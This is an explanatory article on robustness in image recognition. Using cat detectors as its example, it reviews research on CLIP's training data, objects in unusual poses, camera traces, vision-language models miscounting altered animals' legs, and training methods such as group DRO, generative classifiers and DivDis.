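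To test the role of text, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, tags and descriptions of more than 460,000 ImageNet pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They then trained one model on the pictures with this text as captions and another on the same pictures with ordinary labels. The captions brought no real gain in effective robustness. They concluded that the more diverse training pictures were the main cause of CLIP's robustness, and that the other four factors contributed little or nothing.

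That result has two possible explanations. Training on varied pictures might give a model features that also work on kinds of picture missing from its training set. Or the training set, which came from the web, might already include the kinds of picture used in the test. A black-and-white sketch of a cat is new to a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but CLIP's training set probably contained a great many such sketches. If it did, the sketch test doesn't measure how well CLIP performs under a distribution shift.

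Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the second explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They began with LAION's captioned web pictures. For each test picture t, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, using the cosine similarity between representations. They then removed every LAION picture x that was more similar to t than that:

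$$\text{remove } x \text{ if } \cos(v_t, v_x) > \max_{z \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} \cos(v_t, v_z)$$

After this step, no test picture had a closer match in LAION than in ImageNet. A CLIP model trained on the remaining pictures did worse on some tests but still performed well overall. Close matches therefore cannot explain most of CLIP's advantage.

However, the filter removes only the LAION sketches that most resemble a test sketch and leaves other sketches in place. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), by Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, removed whole styles instead. The researchers sorted LAION pictures into natural photographs and renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and trained CLIP models on collections that contained only one of the two. Models trained without a style did much worse on it, and the researchers concluded that training examples of the test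 styles explain a significant part of CLIP's performance. They call its apparent ability to handle new styles an illusion created by web-scale data.

The two results are compatible. A model seems to need some training pictures of the same general kind as the test picture, but it does not need near-copies. Neither experiment removed a breed or any other subtype, so nobody has yet tested a model trained on a web collection with every hairless cat removed. The style results suggest that such a model would recognise Sphynxes less well. This problem would rarely show up in practice, because the web has plenty of Sphynxes.

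If CLIP's success depends largely on what the web contains, that success is little evidence that it will recognise subjects people rarely photograph or caption, such as cats seen through a thermal camera.

### Chairs on their backs

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed *ObjectNet* to show objects in ways that ordinary photographs usually don't. They paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. For instance, a chair might lie on its back on a bathroom floor. The collection is only for testing, and has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also have an ImageNet label.

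Leading classifiers of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Some of the drop came from other objects that appear in many of the pictures, rather than from pose and background. Borji (2020) found in *ObjectNet Dataset* that cropping the pictures to the target object reduced the drop.

Most of the gap has since closed. CLIP scored 72.3% on ObjectNet in 2021, and Meta's Perception Encoder, a later model of the same type, reached about 88% in 2025 (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, *Perception Encoder*). These scores show that large models can cope with unusual positions and settings in general, but they don't measure recall for cats, because ObjectNet contains household goods and no animals.

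Computer-generated pictures can show objects at angles that are hard to photograph. For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues randomly rotated three-dimensional models of familiar objects. The network they tested easily recognised these objects in their usual poses but misclassified them in 97% of possible poses.

Abbas and Deny (2022) compared 38 newer networks in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*. Accuracy was 29.5 points lower on average for rotated objects than for upright ones. Network design and training with text made little difference, but a larger training set reduced the loss. The best network, trained with 300 million additional pictures, lost only 14.5 points.

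*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) also tested people and chat models. People with enough time recognised the rotated objects very well. Image classifiers, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 were much less reliable, but Gemini 1.5 did excellently. When the researchers showed the pictures only briefly, people's accuracy fell to about the level of the networks, although people and networks made different mistakes. People evidently use the extra viewing time for some processing that is missing from a single pass through a classifier.

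Gemini's result shows that current methods can produce a model that recognises objects in unusual poses, but not that most models do. These chat models are also now more than two years old. Tests with rotated objects probably overstate the difficulty for cats, because pictures of a cat curled up asleep are far more common on the web than pictures of an upside-down bus.

### Traces of the camera

Two photographs of the same cat can also differ in ways people do not notice, such as the camera, the lens or the strength of the file compression. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for traces of these differences in the representations of 47 pretrained vision encoders. They froze each encoder and trained a simple classifier to identify how a picture was taken or processed.

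The best vision-language encoders identified with over 80% accuracy which of six compression settings a picture had. In the camera test, the researchers covered 95% of each picture so that its subject could not reveal the camera's maker. All the vision-language encoders still identified the maker, out of nine, more than 20% of the time, and some exceeded 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. Encoders trained without labels or text, such as DINOv2, generally retained weaker traces of this information.

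*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) traces the cause to the training data. Among web pictures with camera records, for example, football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of building plots, and pictures of birds and kitchens differ in exposure time. A model that detects the camera settings therefore gets a small hint about the subject. Similarly, pictures of pet cats might come mostly from phones and pictures of lynxes from cameras with long lenses.

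To test this explanation, the researchers recompressed ImageNet. They assigned one of 22 compression settings to each label and varied how many of that label's pictures used it. The stronger the link between label and setting, the more clearly the trained ResNet-50 detected compression. It also became more sensitive to resizing and camera make, neither of which had been linked to the labels. When the link was strong, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures dropped. A second experiment used three sets of 6.4 million captioned web pictures with weak, natural and strong links between camera settings and subject. Models trained on the set with the strongest links were again the most easily misled by such details.

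Whether the traces change a label depends on which pictures share a compression setting. Ramos and colleagues labelled each test picture by finding the most similar pictures in a labelled collection. In one setup, only pictures with the right label had the same compression setting as the test picture, and in another, only pictures with wrong labels did. For some encoders, accuracy differed greatly between the two. When the researchers assigned settings at random, as in a more realistic collection, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all the pictures had the same setting.

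The camera had a clearer effect on image search. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a phone and an older digital camera, then used one photograph of each pair to search for the other. One encoder found the right picture almost every time when all the wrong pictures came from a different type of camera than the search picture, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type.

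The camera therefore has a minor influence on ordinary labelling, which might tip a close decision between a cat and a lynx. Neither study measured whether it makes a detector miss cats. Stojnić and colleagues reduced the traces by altering or removing colours and blurring pictures during training. A ResNet-50 trained this way also improved from 26.4% to 30.0% on drawings and from 34.5% to 37.7% on paintings and other renditions. But those alterations also weaken texture and colour, so the gains may have little to do with reducing the camera's traces.

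### Five-legged dogs and three-tailed cats

A chat model that accepts pictures can do more than choose a label, so it can also make more kinds of mistakes. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one leg to pictures of 91 animals. They kept only clear results, with 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, and asked five leading models how many legs each animal had.

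The models were right 2.1% of the time. About 94% of their answers were the normal number of legs for the animal, two for birds and four for mammals. People who saw a picture for two seconds gave the right number for 93.8% of the altered animals, and even those who saw it for a fifth of a second were right 50% of the time. On a set of unaltered pictures, the models had answered every question correctly, both when identifying the subject and when counting. Two models released later in 2025, GPT-5 and Grok-4, did little better on the altered animals, scoring 4.8% and 2.6%.

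These figures measure how well the models describe a picture, not whether they recognise its subject. Vo and colleagues asked the models to name only unaltered subjects, so the study doesn't show how often they could name a five-legged dog. But the wrong answers suggest that the models did recognise the animals, since a model has to recognise a bird before it can give the number of legs that birds usually have. The chat models appear to recognise the animal and overlook the alteration, whereas an old-style detector that relied on the missing or altered part might reject the animal altogether.

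Newer models do better on altered pictures, though well below people. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, built 554 pairs of pictures. In one pair, the first picture shows a cat with one tail and the second shows the same cat with two more. Other pairs alter vehicles, buildings, logos and food. The researchers gave 16 models four possible answers to each question:

| Who answered | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
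|---|---|---|
| People (majority of 25) | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | not given here | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | not given here | 62.1% |

Taking the majority of 25 answers removes individual slips, so the figures for people somewhat overstate how well one person would do. The models would also score 25% by guessing among four answers. Even allowing for both, the gap between people and models on altered pictures is large. In over three-quarters of their errors, the models again gave the normal number. Replacing a name such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the subject from the picture.

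When the researchers removed a part, the models gave the normal number 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when they added one. Many real cats have lost a leg, but few have an extra one. A model that writes descriptions for an animal shelter could easily report that a three-legged cat has four legs, even though it would have no trouble finding the cat in the picture.

Later results on the test by Vo and colleagues show further progress. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *BaseRSI*, ran newer models on 128 of its questions in November 2026. These scores cover the whole test, which also includes subjects such as logos, flags and chessboards:

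| Model | Score on the whole test |
|---|---|
| Average of five leading models, early 2025 | 17.1% |
| GPT-5 | 30.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.7% |

The last three rows come from a smaller selection of questions, so the comparison with the first two is approximate. None of them includes a separate score for animals. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 are not their makers' strongest models.

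Models also struggle to count when no expected answer misleads them. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, July 2026) found that no model tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored above 60% on counting things in pictures. But students had picked the questions because models from late 2025 failed them, so the scores are a poor measure of how often models miscount in everyday use.

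### Where the extra leg gets lost

A wrong count could mean that the vision encoder doesn't capture the extra leg, or that the language part of the model doesn't use that information. Vo and colleagues tested this in a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, by training a simple classifier on the output of its vision encoder to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time. The full model, which uses the same encoder, scored 49.7%, no better than guessing, because it answered "four" for almost every picture.

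This resembles the detectors whose inner layers represented birds or cats that the last layer got wrong. However, the images of five-legged animals had gone through an extra round of editing by an image generator, and vision encoders register traces of image processing, so the classifier may have detected some of the editing as well as the legs. This is less of a worry because the classifier also scored 99.4% on a control with plain drawings of four or five rectangles, so the encoder can represent a difference between four and five.

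*CounterCount* supports the same conclusion with larger models. Transformers give each part of a picture a weight, called attention, when they produce an answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the parts to be counted received 35% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. When Alzahrani and colleagues raised the attention on those parts, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 3.3 points on average across 14 models. Blurring everything else, which made the animal harder to recognise, added 4.3 points, as did warning the models that some pictures had been altered. Letting four models reason before answering added 3.8 points. None of these steps came close to closing the gap with people.

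Training models to count has a larger but narrow effect. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small Qwen models to count the legs of simple computer-drawn animals. Both models' scores on the altered animals from Vo and colleagues rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%. They improved much less on altered objects other than animals.

Zhang and colleagues achieved more by changing how the model looks at a picture. They had Qwen3.8-27B propose improvements based on its own failures and kept two, a finer view of the picture and a step-by-step counting procedure. After they built both into the model's weights, its score on the whole test rose from 74.7% to 91.1%. The model had developed the two changes partly on other questions from the same test, but it also improved by an average of 6.1 points on five sets of questions not used to develop them.

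## Which training methods help a detector recognise more kinds of cat?

When collecting millions more pictures isn't possible, a detector can still be trained differently on the existing ones. Several methods greatly improve recognition of groups that are rare in the training set. For subtypes missing from the training set, published methods raise accuracy on Living-17 by only a few percentage points, while the gap between seen and unseen subtypes is about 34 points.

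### Altering the training pictures

A network is less likely to depend on a single feature if some training pictures lack it. Santurkar and colleagues tested four ways of altering the training pictures for the BREEDS tasks. One, random erasing, is applied to half of the pictures and blocks out a rectangle covering 2% to 33% of the area. If the rectangle hides a cat's ears, the network has to recognise the cat by something else. Another adds Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. A third replaces the pictures' textures with those of a painting, as Geirhos and colleagues did.

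The fourth method, adversarial training, searches at each step for the small change to a picture that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the changed picture. If θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the change and ε for its largest permitted size, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

This discourages the network from using faint patterns that a tiny change can destroy.

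Here are the results for ResNet-18 on Living-17. The last column shows accuracy on unseen subtypes after the researchers retrained the model's last layer on labelled pictures of those subtypes.

| Training pictures | Seen subtypes | Unseen subtypes | Unseen, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.0% | 58.2% | 83.4% |
| Random erasing | 93.1% | 59.6% | 85.1% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | 90.4% | 55.8% | 83.0% |
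| Gaussian noise | 80.1% | 46.2% | 77.3% |
| Repainted | 79.2% | 44.0% | 72.7% |

Across the four BREEDS tasks and two networks, random erasing raised accuracy on unseen subtypes in six cases and lowered it in two, never by more than 1.4 points. The gain could be chance, since each accuracy figure for unseen subtypes has a margin of error of more than two points. The researchers did not search widely for the best settings, so Gaussian noise might do less harm at a lower strength.

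Training on repainted pictures lowered accuracy on unseen subtypes by 14 points, even though it teaches networks to rely on shape. Part of the drop probably comes from the difference between repainted and ordinary pictures, since accuracy on seen subtypes also fell, by 13 points. But accuracy on unseen subtypes also fell as a share of accuracy on seen ones, from 63% to 55%. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that texture may be an important feature in these tasks, especially for unseen subtypes.

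That could happen with fur, for example. A tiger cat and a Persian have different faces, but both have fur, which separates them from the lizards, crabs and beetles in Living-17. Repainting removes this shared feature. A new last layer did not make up for the loss, so the inner layers had evidently learned less useful features. Removing texture might still help a detector recognise a Sphynx, but BREEDS has no Sphynx label for testing this.

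### Protecting the worst group

Reweighting methods leave the pictures alone and change how much each one counts. They usually start from groups, such as outdoor tabbies, and aim to improve worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group the network recognises least well. The best-known method is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give its objective as

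$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\big[L(\theta;\, x,\, y)\big]$$

where P_g is the distribution of pictures in group g. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures, while group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group. Suppose that training could produce either of two networks:

| Kind of cat | Share of cat pictures | Loss, network A | Loss, network B |
|---|---|---|---|
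| Indoor tabbies | 80% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Outdoor tabbies | 15% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Sphynxes | 5% | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Ordinary training favours A, whose average loss is 0.26, compared with 0.46 for B. If someone has marked the indoor and outdoor tabbies as groups, group DRO favours B, because the higher of its two group losses is 0.4, compared with 1.0 for A. B's loss also stays at or below 0.4 on any new mixture of indoor and outdoor tabbies, since an average of the two losses can't exceed the larger one.

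But nobody marked the Sphynxes as a group, and their loss triples. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is a general risk. Any division of the data into two or more groups includes at least one group whose omission has one of two results. Either the ordinary network was already a best solution for the remaining groups, so group DRO need not improve on it, or some best solution for the remaining groups does worse than the ordinary network on the omitted group. The proof doesn't show that every omitted group suffers. In the example, if all three groups were marked, group DRO would favour A, whose worst loss is 1.0, over B, whose worst loss is 1.5.

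### Reweighting without group labels

Just Train Twice needs no group labels for its training pictures. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes its two stages. The first trains an ordinary network for a few passes through the pictures and records those with a high loss. The second trains a new network on a set with several copies of those pictures. If the first network relies on sofas to recognise cats, pictures of outdoor cats will be among those it gets wrong, so the second network will be trained on them more often.

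Just Train Twice relies on difficult pictures mostly belonging to neglected groups. Some are instead mislabelled, like the tigers among ImageNet's tiger cats, and repeating those would teach the network the wrong category. Researchers also usually use group labels to choose the method's settings, such as how long to train the first network. When the settings were chosen without group labels, the method did worse than ordinary training on the photographs of blond and dark-haired celebrities in both comparisons that tested it. Its worst-group accuracy was 48.3%, compared with 57.6% for ordinary training, in the study by Yang and colleagues, and 42.1%, compared with 50.5%, in the one by Li and colleagues.

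Gourabathina and colleagues propose a gentler correction, called MARLA, which leaves the trained network in place. On pictures held back from the first round of training, they give picture i a weight based on p_i, the probability of its right label:

$$\mu_i \propto e^{\gamma (1 - p_i)}$$

With γ set to 4, a picture whose correct label gets a probability of 0.10 has about 25 times the weight of one at 0.90. The weights have an upper limit, so a few extremely hard pictures can't outweigh the rest. MARLA then finds the few directions in which the representations of the heavily weighted pictures vary most, and adjusts the label scores along those directions only.

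Without group labels, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and came within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. It beat ordinary training by 6.1 points on one set of hospital records but by only 0.9 on another. The training data included every group in these tests.

### What reweighting cannot do

Changing a breed's weight cannot help if the breed has no training pictures. Its contribution to the training loss is its weight multiplied by the sum of its pictures' losses, and that sum is zero if there are no pictures.

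Yang and colleagues confirmed this limit in the largest comparison of such methods. They trained over 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 datasets of pictures, text and medical data. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings on each dataset, then repeated the best combination with three random seeds. The table shows changes in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training. It comes from a part of the study in which they balanced the groups while training either the last layer or the inner layers. Where group labels were missing, they balanced the class labels instead.

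| Problem in the training data | Balanced last layer | Balanced inner layers |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut predicts the label | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Some labels are rare | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Some subtypes or settings are rare | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Some subtypes or settings are missing | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Balancing the last layer helped a lot with shortcuts, as last-layer retraining did on Waterbirds. Neither kind of balancing helped with missing subtypes. On a cats-versus-dogs task with a misleading feature, ordinary training already reached 82.1% accuracy on the worst group. The best method, which trains the network normally and then fits a reweighted last layer, reached 85.1%.

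The study also included Living-17, where the worst group is the category with the lowest accuracy. Ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 27.7%. Three methods that give rare labels more weight also scored exactly 27.7%, because every label has the same number of training pictures, so the weights change nothing. Just Train Twice scored 28.3%, group DRO 31.1%, and the method with a reweighted last layer 33.1%. Rebalancing can't explain that last gain either, so the second round of training may have helped in some other way. Each category has only 100 test pictures, so the worst score is an unstable measure.

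The researchers' advice on choosing between training runs is more widely useful. Across six datasets, picking the run with the best overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that was on average 15.0 points below the best available. Picking the run with the highest accuracy on its worst label reduced that gap to 1.8 points and needed no group labels.

On several datasets, however, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. A cat detector tuned only to miss fewer outdoor cats could likewise start mistaking more lynxes for cats.

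### Which label best accounts for the whole picture?

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the picture. It can stop learning once a few features settle the answer. A generative classifier learns the reverse, which is how probable a picture is given the label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_k p(x \mid k)\,P(k)}$$

Suppose the model gives a picture of a Persian a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹ given the label "cat" and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ given the label "dog". If both labels are equally common, the probability of "cat" given the picture is 80%. Only the ratio of the first two probabilities matters, even though both are tiny, as they might be for a breed missing from training.

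Li and colleagues built such classifiers from diffusion models, the kind of network behind many picture generators. A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise that someone has added to a picture. To classify a picture, the researchers added noise to it and had the model predict that noise once for each label. They repeated this with 100 samples of noise and chose the label with the smallest average error:

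$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon\|^2\big]$$

Here ε is the added noise, x_t the noisy picture at noise level t, and ε_θ the model's prediction.

To predict noise everywhere in a cat picture, the model has to learn about the ears, muzzle, fur and sofa. Its gradient also doesn't vanish once it labels the picture correctly, because it can always assign the picture a higher probability. Li and colleagues tested this on a set of online comments. An ordinary classifier's gradients on the common group soon shrank towards zero, while a generative classifier's gradients stayed about equal for common and rare groups and grew slightly.

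The December 2025 version of their paper reports five main tests, four with pictures and one with text. The researchers used no group labels to train the models or choose settings.

| Test | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| Hair colour of celebrities, worst group | 50.5% | 42.1% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 78.3% | 65.8% | 90.8% |
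| Later satellite pictures, worst region | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Online comments, worst group | 53.3% | 55.6% | 61.4% |

These are large gains, and model size doesn't seem to explain them. Larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, and on the comments a generative model scored 61.4%, compared with 35.7% for an ordinary model of identical design. But accuracy on ordinary test comments fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

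The Waterbirds comparison also favours the generative classifier. The ordinary networks started from random weights, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues' pretrained network reached 74.9% even before they retrained its last layer. The generative classifier used a picture compressor that other researchers had trained on additional pictures. With a simple compressor trained only on Waterbirds, its score fell to 61.7%, still almost twice the ordinary networks' score.

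On Living-17, the generative classifier did better on unseen subtypes than its accuracy on seen ones would predict. The effect was much stronger on Entity-30. Li and colleagues show both results only as charts and took the numbers for ordinary networks from BREEDS.

A simplified model suggests when the approach should work. The label y is +1 or −1. A real feature has an average of y and a standard deviation of σ, while a shortcut equals y in 90% of examples and −y in the rest. Linear discriminant analysis is a simple generative classifier. When features vary independently within each label, it gives each one a weight equal to the difference between the two labels' averages divided by the feature's variance:

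$$w_{\text{real}} = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad w_{\text{shortcut}} = \frac{1.6}{0.36} \approx 4.4$$

If σ is 0.15, the real feature gets a weight of 89 and the shortcut hardly matters. In Li and colleagues' simulations of this case, the generative classifier almost ignored the shortcut after only 16 examples, while an ordinary classifier needed thousands. If σ is 0.6, the real feature's weight drops to 5.6, not far above the shortcut's, and in the simulations the generative classifier did consistently worse than the ordinary one. The generative classifier's advantage may therefore be smaller for a category whose real features vary a lot, as the faces of different cat breeds do.

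Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, doubt that the benefit comes from the generative approach itself. They built a generative classifier from an autoregressive model, which predicts a picture in steps from coarse to fine, and compared it with other classifiers on 100 ImageNet labels. The last column gives the computation per picture in billions of operations.

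| Classifier | ImageNet | Sketches | ObjectNet | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 45.5% | 34.7% | 4.1 |
| Diffusion | 90.3% | 53.7% | 29.4% | 415,056 |
| Autoregressive | 89.3% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 4,649 |

The diffusion classifier beat ResNet-50 on sketches, but the autoregressive one did much worse. Chen and colleagues therefore suspect that the advantage comes from learning to remove noise. Neither generative classifier did better than ResNet-50 on ObjectNet's household objects. The diffusion classifier also needed about 100,000 times as much computation as ResNet-50, which is a serious obstacle. A detector with only two labels would need less, because the computation grows with the number of labels.

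### Telling the network that a cat is a mammal

A network can also learn from extra labels how categories are related. In *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks Helps in Subpopulation Shift*, Mukherjee, Garg and Roy (2021) gave ResNet-18 several output layers, one for each level of a hierarchy. For a picture of a dog, the first layer is trained to output "mammal", the second "carnivore" and the third "dog". None of the layers is trained to name breeds.

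A picture trains a lower level only if the network has labelled it correctly at every level above. If V is 1 when all the earlier answers are right and 0 otherwise, the loss at level l is

$$L_l = V_{1 \to l} \times \text{cross-entropy}(F_l(x),\, y_l)$$

where F_l(x) is the network's answer at that level and y_l the right label. The researchers expected the broader labels to keep the network from fitting its idea of a dog too closely to the breeds in its training set.

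| Task | Seen, ordinary | Seen, hierarchical | Unseen, ordinary | Unseen, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 92.3% | 93.2% | 57.0% | 60.5% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.3% | 87.4% | 42.1% | 42.9% |

The Living-17 figures are averages over five training runs. Accuracy also rose by about three points on two other selections of unseen subtypes for the same 17 categories. The gain was much smaller on Non-living-26, whose hierarchy has one more level. Fewer pictures reach the lowest level of a deep hierarchy, which may explain both the smaller gain and the lower accuracy on seen subtypes.

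Mukherjee and colleagues also measured how far apart the right and wrong labels were in the hierarchy. On Living-17, the average distance fell by about 11%, partly because there were fewer mistakes. Mistaking a cat for a fox is a smaller error than mistaking it for a crab. That difference could matter to someone sorting wildlife pictures, but not to someone who only needs to detect cats, because the cat is missed in both cases.

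### Rival detectors that fit the same labels

The methods so far produce one network, even when the training pictures fit several different rules equally well. In a probably untrue story, the Pentagon once ordered a tank detector that learned to tell sunny days from overcast ones, because all the tank pictures were taken on sunny days. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, of the company Aligned AI, recreated this situation in their work on what they call concept extrapolation. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and trained a version of CLIP to tell them apart. It separated the training pictures perfectly, but on new pictures with a weaker link between tanks and brightness, it ranked many pictures by their brightness.

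Their program then used the new, unlabelled pictures to find a second rule that also fitted the original labels. A person could see how the two rules differed by looking at the two pictures on which they disagreed most, and the second rule picked out the tanks. The account includes no accuracy figures and no explanation of how the program works.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, published a full method of this kind, called DivDis. Their example is a classifier trained on cows in grass and camels on sand, which could learn either the animals or the backgrounds. DivDis trains two last layers, or heads, on top of shared inner layers. Both heads have to label the training pictures correctly, but on unlabelled new pictures their answers have to be statistically independent. The measure of dependence is the mutual information between the two answers:

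$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose each head answers "cow" for half the pictures. If the heads always agree, I is 0.69. It is also 0.69 if they always disagree, because one head could then be the other with its answers reversed. If they agree on exactly half the pictures, I is 0, which can happen when one head uses the animal and the other uses the background. A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in a desert, and keeps the head that gets more of them right.

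Lee and colleagues used 16 such labels in most experiments. In tests where the shortcut predicted every training label, DivDis with four labels did better than two standard ways of retraining a network with 128 labels. An ordinary ensemble would be less useful here, because its members tend to learn the same easy feature.

DivDis works best when the two rules disagree on half of the new pictures, which is unlikely for cats. Suppose 10% of the new pictures show either a cat outdoors or a living room without a cat. A perfect cat detector and a perfect living-room detector would disagree only on that 10%, and their mutual information would be 0.37. DivDis would penalise this correct pair and push the heads to disagree about ordinary cats on sofas as well. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) goes further by training a second model to fit the labels while disagreeing as much as possible with the first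 on other data.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called ACE, which encourages disagreement only on the new pictures where the heads already disagree most. The user sets the minimum share of new pictures on which the heads should disagree. With 1,000 new pictures and a minimum of 10%, ACE picks the 50 that come closest to being labelled "cat" by the first head and "not cat" by the second, and the 50 that come closest to the reverse. It trains the heads to give those labels more confidently, then picks again.

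Daniels and colleagues used six sets of pictures and text in which a shortcut predicted every training label, and varied how often the shortcut and the intended rule disagreed on the new data. When ACE was set to assume a disagreement rate of at least 10%, it did best when the true rate was 10%, and its accuracy fell as the rate rose. With the minimum set to 50%, it did best at true rates of 50% and above and poorly below that. Users therefore still need a rough idea of how often the rules will disagree, though the researchers also offer a way to estimate this without labels.

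When a breed is missing from the labelled pictures, these methods have an advantage over reweighting because they can also learn from unlabelled ones. A head that relies on fur and one that relies on faces will disagree about Sphynxes, but this disagreement can only be seen if the new pictures include some. None of these experiments held out breeds, and cats have many more than two features that could explain the labels.

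### Finding the missed cats before use

A builder who knows which cats a detector misses can collect pictures of them. Suppose a test set has 10,000 cat pictures, including ten of Sphynxes, and the detector recognises 20% of Sphynxes and 97% of other cats. It misses 8 Sphynxes and about 300 other cats, so Sphynxes are 0.1% of all the cats but 2.6% of the missed ones. Software can sort the missed pictures into clusters with similar representations, and a person who sees several hairless cats together will quickly notice what they share.

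Gourabathina and colleagues list several automatic ways to infer such groups, including clustering a network's representations and using an ensemble. Training on broad labels blurs the differences between subtypes, so clustering the missed pictures with a separate pretrained network may work better. MARLA finds directions in the representation where errors concentrate, but a person still has to look at the pictures to learn what those directions mean.

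Developers can also check a generative classifier by looking at the images it generates. Li and colleagues generated portraits at successive stages of training on the celebrity photographs and found that blond men became more probable. A cat detector's builder could similarly generate a thousand cats and look for missing breeds. A missing breed is only a warning sign, since the model may still recognise cats that it rarely generates.

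For all these checks, people have to gather and label pictures from the place where the detector will be used, and decide which groups matter. In the hip fracture study, a radiologist had to decide on the groups. Gourabathina and colleagues point out that the groups can also change after a system goes into use. During the COVID-19 pandemic, new variants and vaccines changed which groups of patients doctors needed to tell apart.

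Cat breeds are easier because breed registries already list them. Before training, a builder can use such a list to collect test pictures of every breed, including those too rare to turn up in a random sample. Each breed needs a fair number of pictures, though. If a detector recognises all of 30 randomly chosen Sphynx pictures, its true recall for the breed could still be as low as 90%, at 95% confidence. Showing that recall is at least 99% takes about 300 pictures with no misses.

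## Has a network that misses some cats learned the concept of a cat?

A detector that recognised every breed on a registry's list would sort cats correctly, but a person who has the concept of a cat also knows that a cat is an animal, that it usually has four legs and fur, and that it is more like a dog than an elephant. Whether a network that misses Sphynxes has the concept depends partly on how much of this knowledge the concept requires.

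### Sorting cats and knowing what a cat is

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, uses a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Gottlob Frege. The extension of a concept is the collection of things that fall under it, so the extension of "cat" is all cats. The meaning of a concept, or its intension, includes its relations to other concepts, such as "a cat is an animal". For Räz, having a concept depends on abilities and does not require consciousness or mental states, so a network could have one.

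On this account, a network can have part of a concept. Its labelled pictures show only some of the things the concept applies to. Su and colleagues' ResNet-50 learned to sort much of the rest, recognising about two-thirds of the cats of subtypes it had not seen in training.

A network may also learn some of the meaning without any labels for it. Räz cites a network that other researchers trained to recognise scenes, such as airfields and hangars. One of its units responded to aeroplanes, which help to identify both scenes. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* quotes a similar observation about a dog-head detector that a network built from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, though it calls the question in its title open. In the same way, a classifier of cats and dogs may develop features for fur and paws that count towards both labels. Räz takes such shared features as evidence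 that networks learn relations between concepts as well as which pictures belong to which label.

Räz stresses that researchers can misidentify these inner concepts, because they work from a limited set of pictures and several concepts will fit any such set. Where a person sees an aeroplane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. One method, testing with concept activation vectors, lets researchers choose the examples themselves. They collect pictures of, say, fur and a set of random pictures, then find the flat boundary that best separates the two groups in one of the network's layers. The direction at right angles to that boundary stands for "fur", and they measure how closely it aligns with the direction for "cat". But if all the fur pictures show tabbies, the direction may stand for stripes instead. Räz suggests checking each result with several independent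 methods, and with artificial pictures in which every part has a label.

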